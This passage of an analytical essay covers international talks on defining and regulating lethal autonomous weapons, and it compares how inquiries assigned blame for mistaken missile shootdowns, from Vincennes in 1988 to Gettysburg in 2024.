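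The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Under wording like this, *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* would not have counted as LAWS, because someone on board ordered the launches. Patriot in automatic mode with its launchers ready probably would have.

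A state could therefore keep a system outside the definition by adding an approval button. Campaigners could reply that a person who accepts every label within seconds doesn't really intervene, but the draft sets no minimum time or amount of evidence for approval.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, and the final version leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as references to design and development. Those parts could have required a display to show why a target had its label.

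UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries also removed a requirement that a person verify AI-selected targets before a strike. That requirement would have been the provision closest to the approver's task.

At the convention's review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026, states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

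Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Supporters also want safeguards that guarantee meaningful human control, which they think voluntary principles can't provide.

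The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, and that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement. Le Poidevin of Reuters reports that Russia, India and Türkiye consider the existing laws of war sufficient. Their position has some basis, because the duty to verify applies whatever the weapon. But their position leaves open what verification means when a computer has done most of the target classification, and new rules could settle that.

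The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. In a paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) urged states not to narrow the draft definition. A broad definition would help with systems that people only monitor, but even the ICRC's proposals would do little when a person must approve each attack and can't see why the computer proposed it.

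Because the convention works by consensus, any one member can block a treaty under it. The UN General Assembly could host talks without unanimity, and in October 163 states voted in one of its committees for a resolution on negotiating an instrument. A treaty negotiated there would not bind states that stay out, which could include several that already use AI targeting tools. It might still influence them over time, as Protocol I has influenced American policy even though the United States has not ratified it.

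### Who answers for a mistake

Inquiries have judged the people involved in mistaken shootdowns very differently.

| Case | Equipment and data | Findings or action against people |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct altitude and civil code on the read-outs | Crowe found no culpable conduct |
| Tornado, 2003 | No IFF reply, very broad missile criteria | The crew had followed the rules of engagement |
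| F/A-18, 2003 | A missile track that did not exist, by Hawley's account | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Radar not realigned with north | An Iranian court convicted ten people in 2023, with the longest sentence for the unit's commander |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Faulty IFF and data-link equipment | Investigators called the captain's decision neither responsible nor prudent |

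The captain of the cruiser *Vincennes* escaped blame for killing 290 people, even though his ship had correct data on board. This is surprising because the captain of the cruiser *Gettysburg*, whose equipment was failing, received harsh criticism for a shootdown that both aviators survived.

Part of the explanation is the standard the reviewers applied. Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes, but he judged Rogers by what others had told him and the minute or so he had to decide. Under that standard, each false report is also an excuse for the next person who relies on it. General Crist had wanted to censure the air-warfare adviser for passing on the false report of a descent. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci followed Crowe's advice and took no action.

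The *Gettysburg* investigators considered the failing equipment but did not accept it as an excuse. They seem to have asked what he should have found out as well as what he knew. That was reasonable, since he could expect American jets to return to an American carrier, whereas Rogers faced an aircraft from a hostile airfield during a gun battle. Outsiders can't fully test this comparison because of the blacked-out conclusions.

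The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish offers a less flattering explanation for such findings in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), arguing that the nearest human operator often takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it rather than a driver. Operators are blamed because law and public opinion still place responsibility on one person at the controls, although control is now spread over many people and machines.

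One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room lamp went out when the system signalled a valve to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve was shut. But it had stuck open, and cooling water was escaping. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the lamp had never shown the valve's actual position. A half diamond can mislead in the same way, because it shows only that somebody or something assigned the identity "hostile".

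The shootdowns support Elish's argument only in part. The tactical director in 2003 fits it well, since he faced a reprimand for not aborting an interceptor that had launched because of an arrangement set up days earlier. On *Vincennes*, nobody was punished, but Fogarty still traced the disaster to human error and praised Aegis's performance. The *Gettysburg* case is mixed, because the Navy left the equipment faults out of its public summary but also paid to correct faults in Aegis. Elish worked from selected cases, so she describes a recurring pattern but can't show how common it is.

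Holding commanders responsible avoids some of this unfairness. Hours before an operator has one minute to decide, a commander can demand a test of the IFF equipment, learn the return schedule, add a second source of evidence or keep the launchers on standby. Under US Navy regulations, a captain already has absolute responsibility for the ship and can delegate authority but not responsibility. Commanders who expect to be held responsible for a wrong label also have a reason to find out how often such errors occur.

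Criminal law rarely applies to these cases. Commanders can be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but an honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime, because the offence of attacking civilians requires intent. The committee of 2000 found that the aircrew who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for NATO should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought criminal charges against senior leaders inappropriate, because another agency had supplied the false information. The consequences are mostly reprimand, dismissal and compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

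The Pentagon's statement to NOTUS said responsibility lay with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Software can't be held responsible, but it can be a mistake to hold only the commander responsible. Officials also make decisions they can be held to account for when they approve a display, accept a faulty program or choose which defects to report to ships. If Eyer is right that the Navy knew of the faults and had not told *Gettysburg*, those officials share responsibility with the captain. The captain would still have to explain why nobody asked the carrier which jets were in the air.
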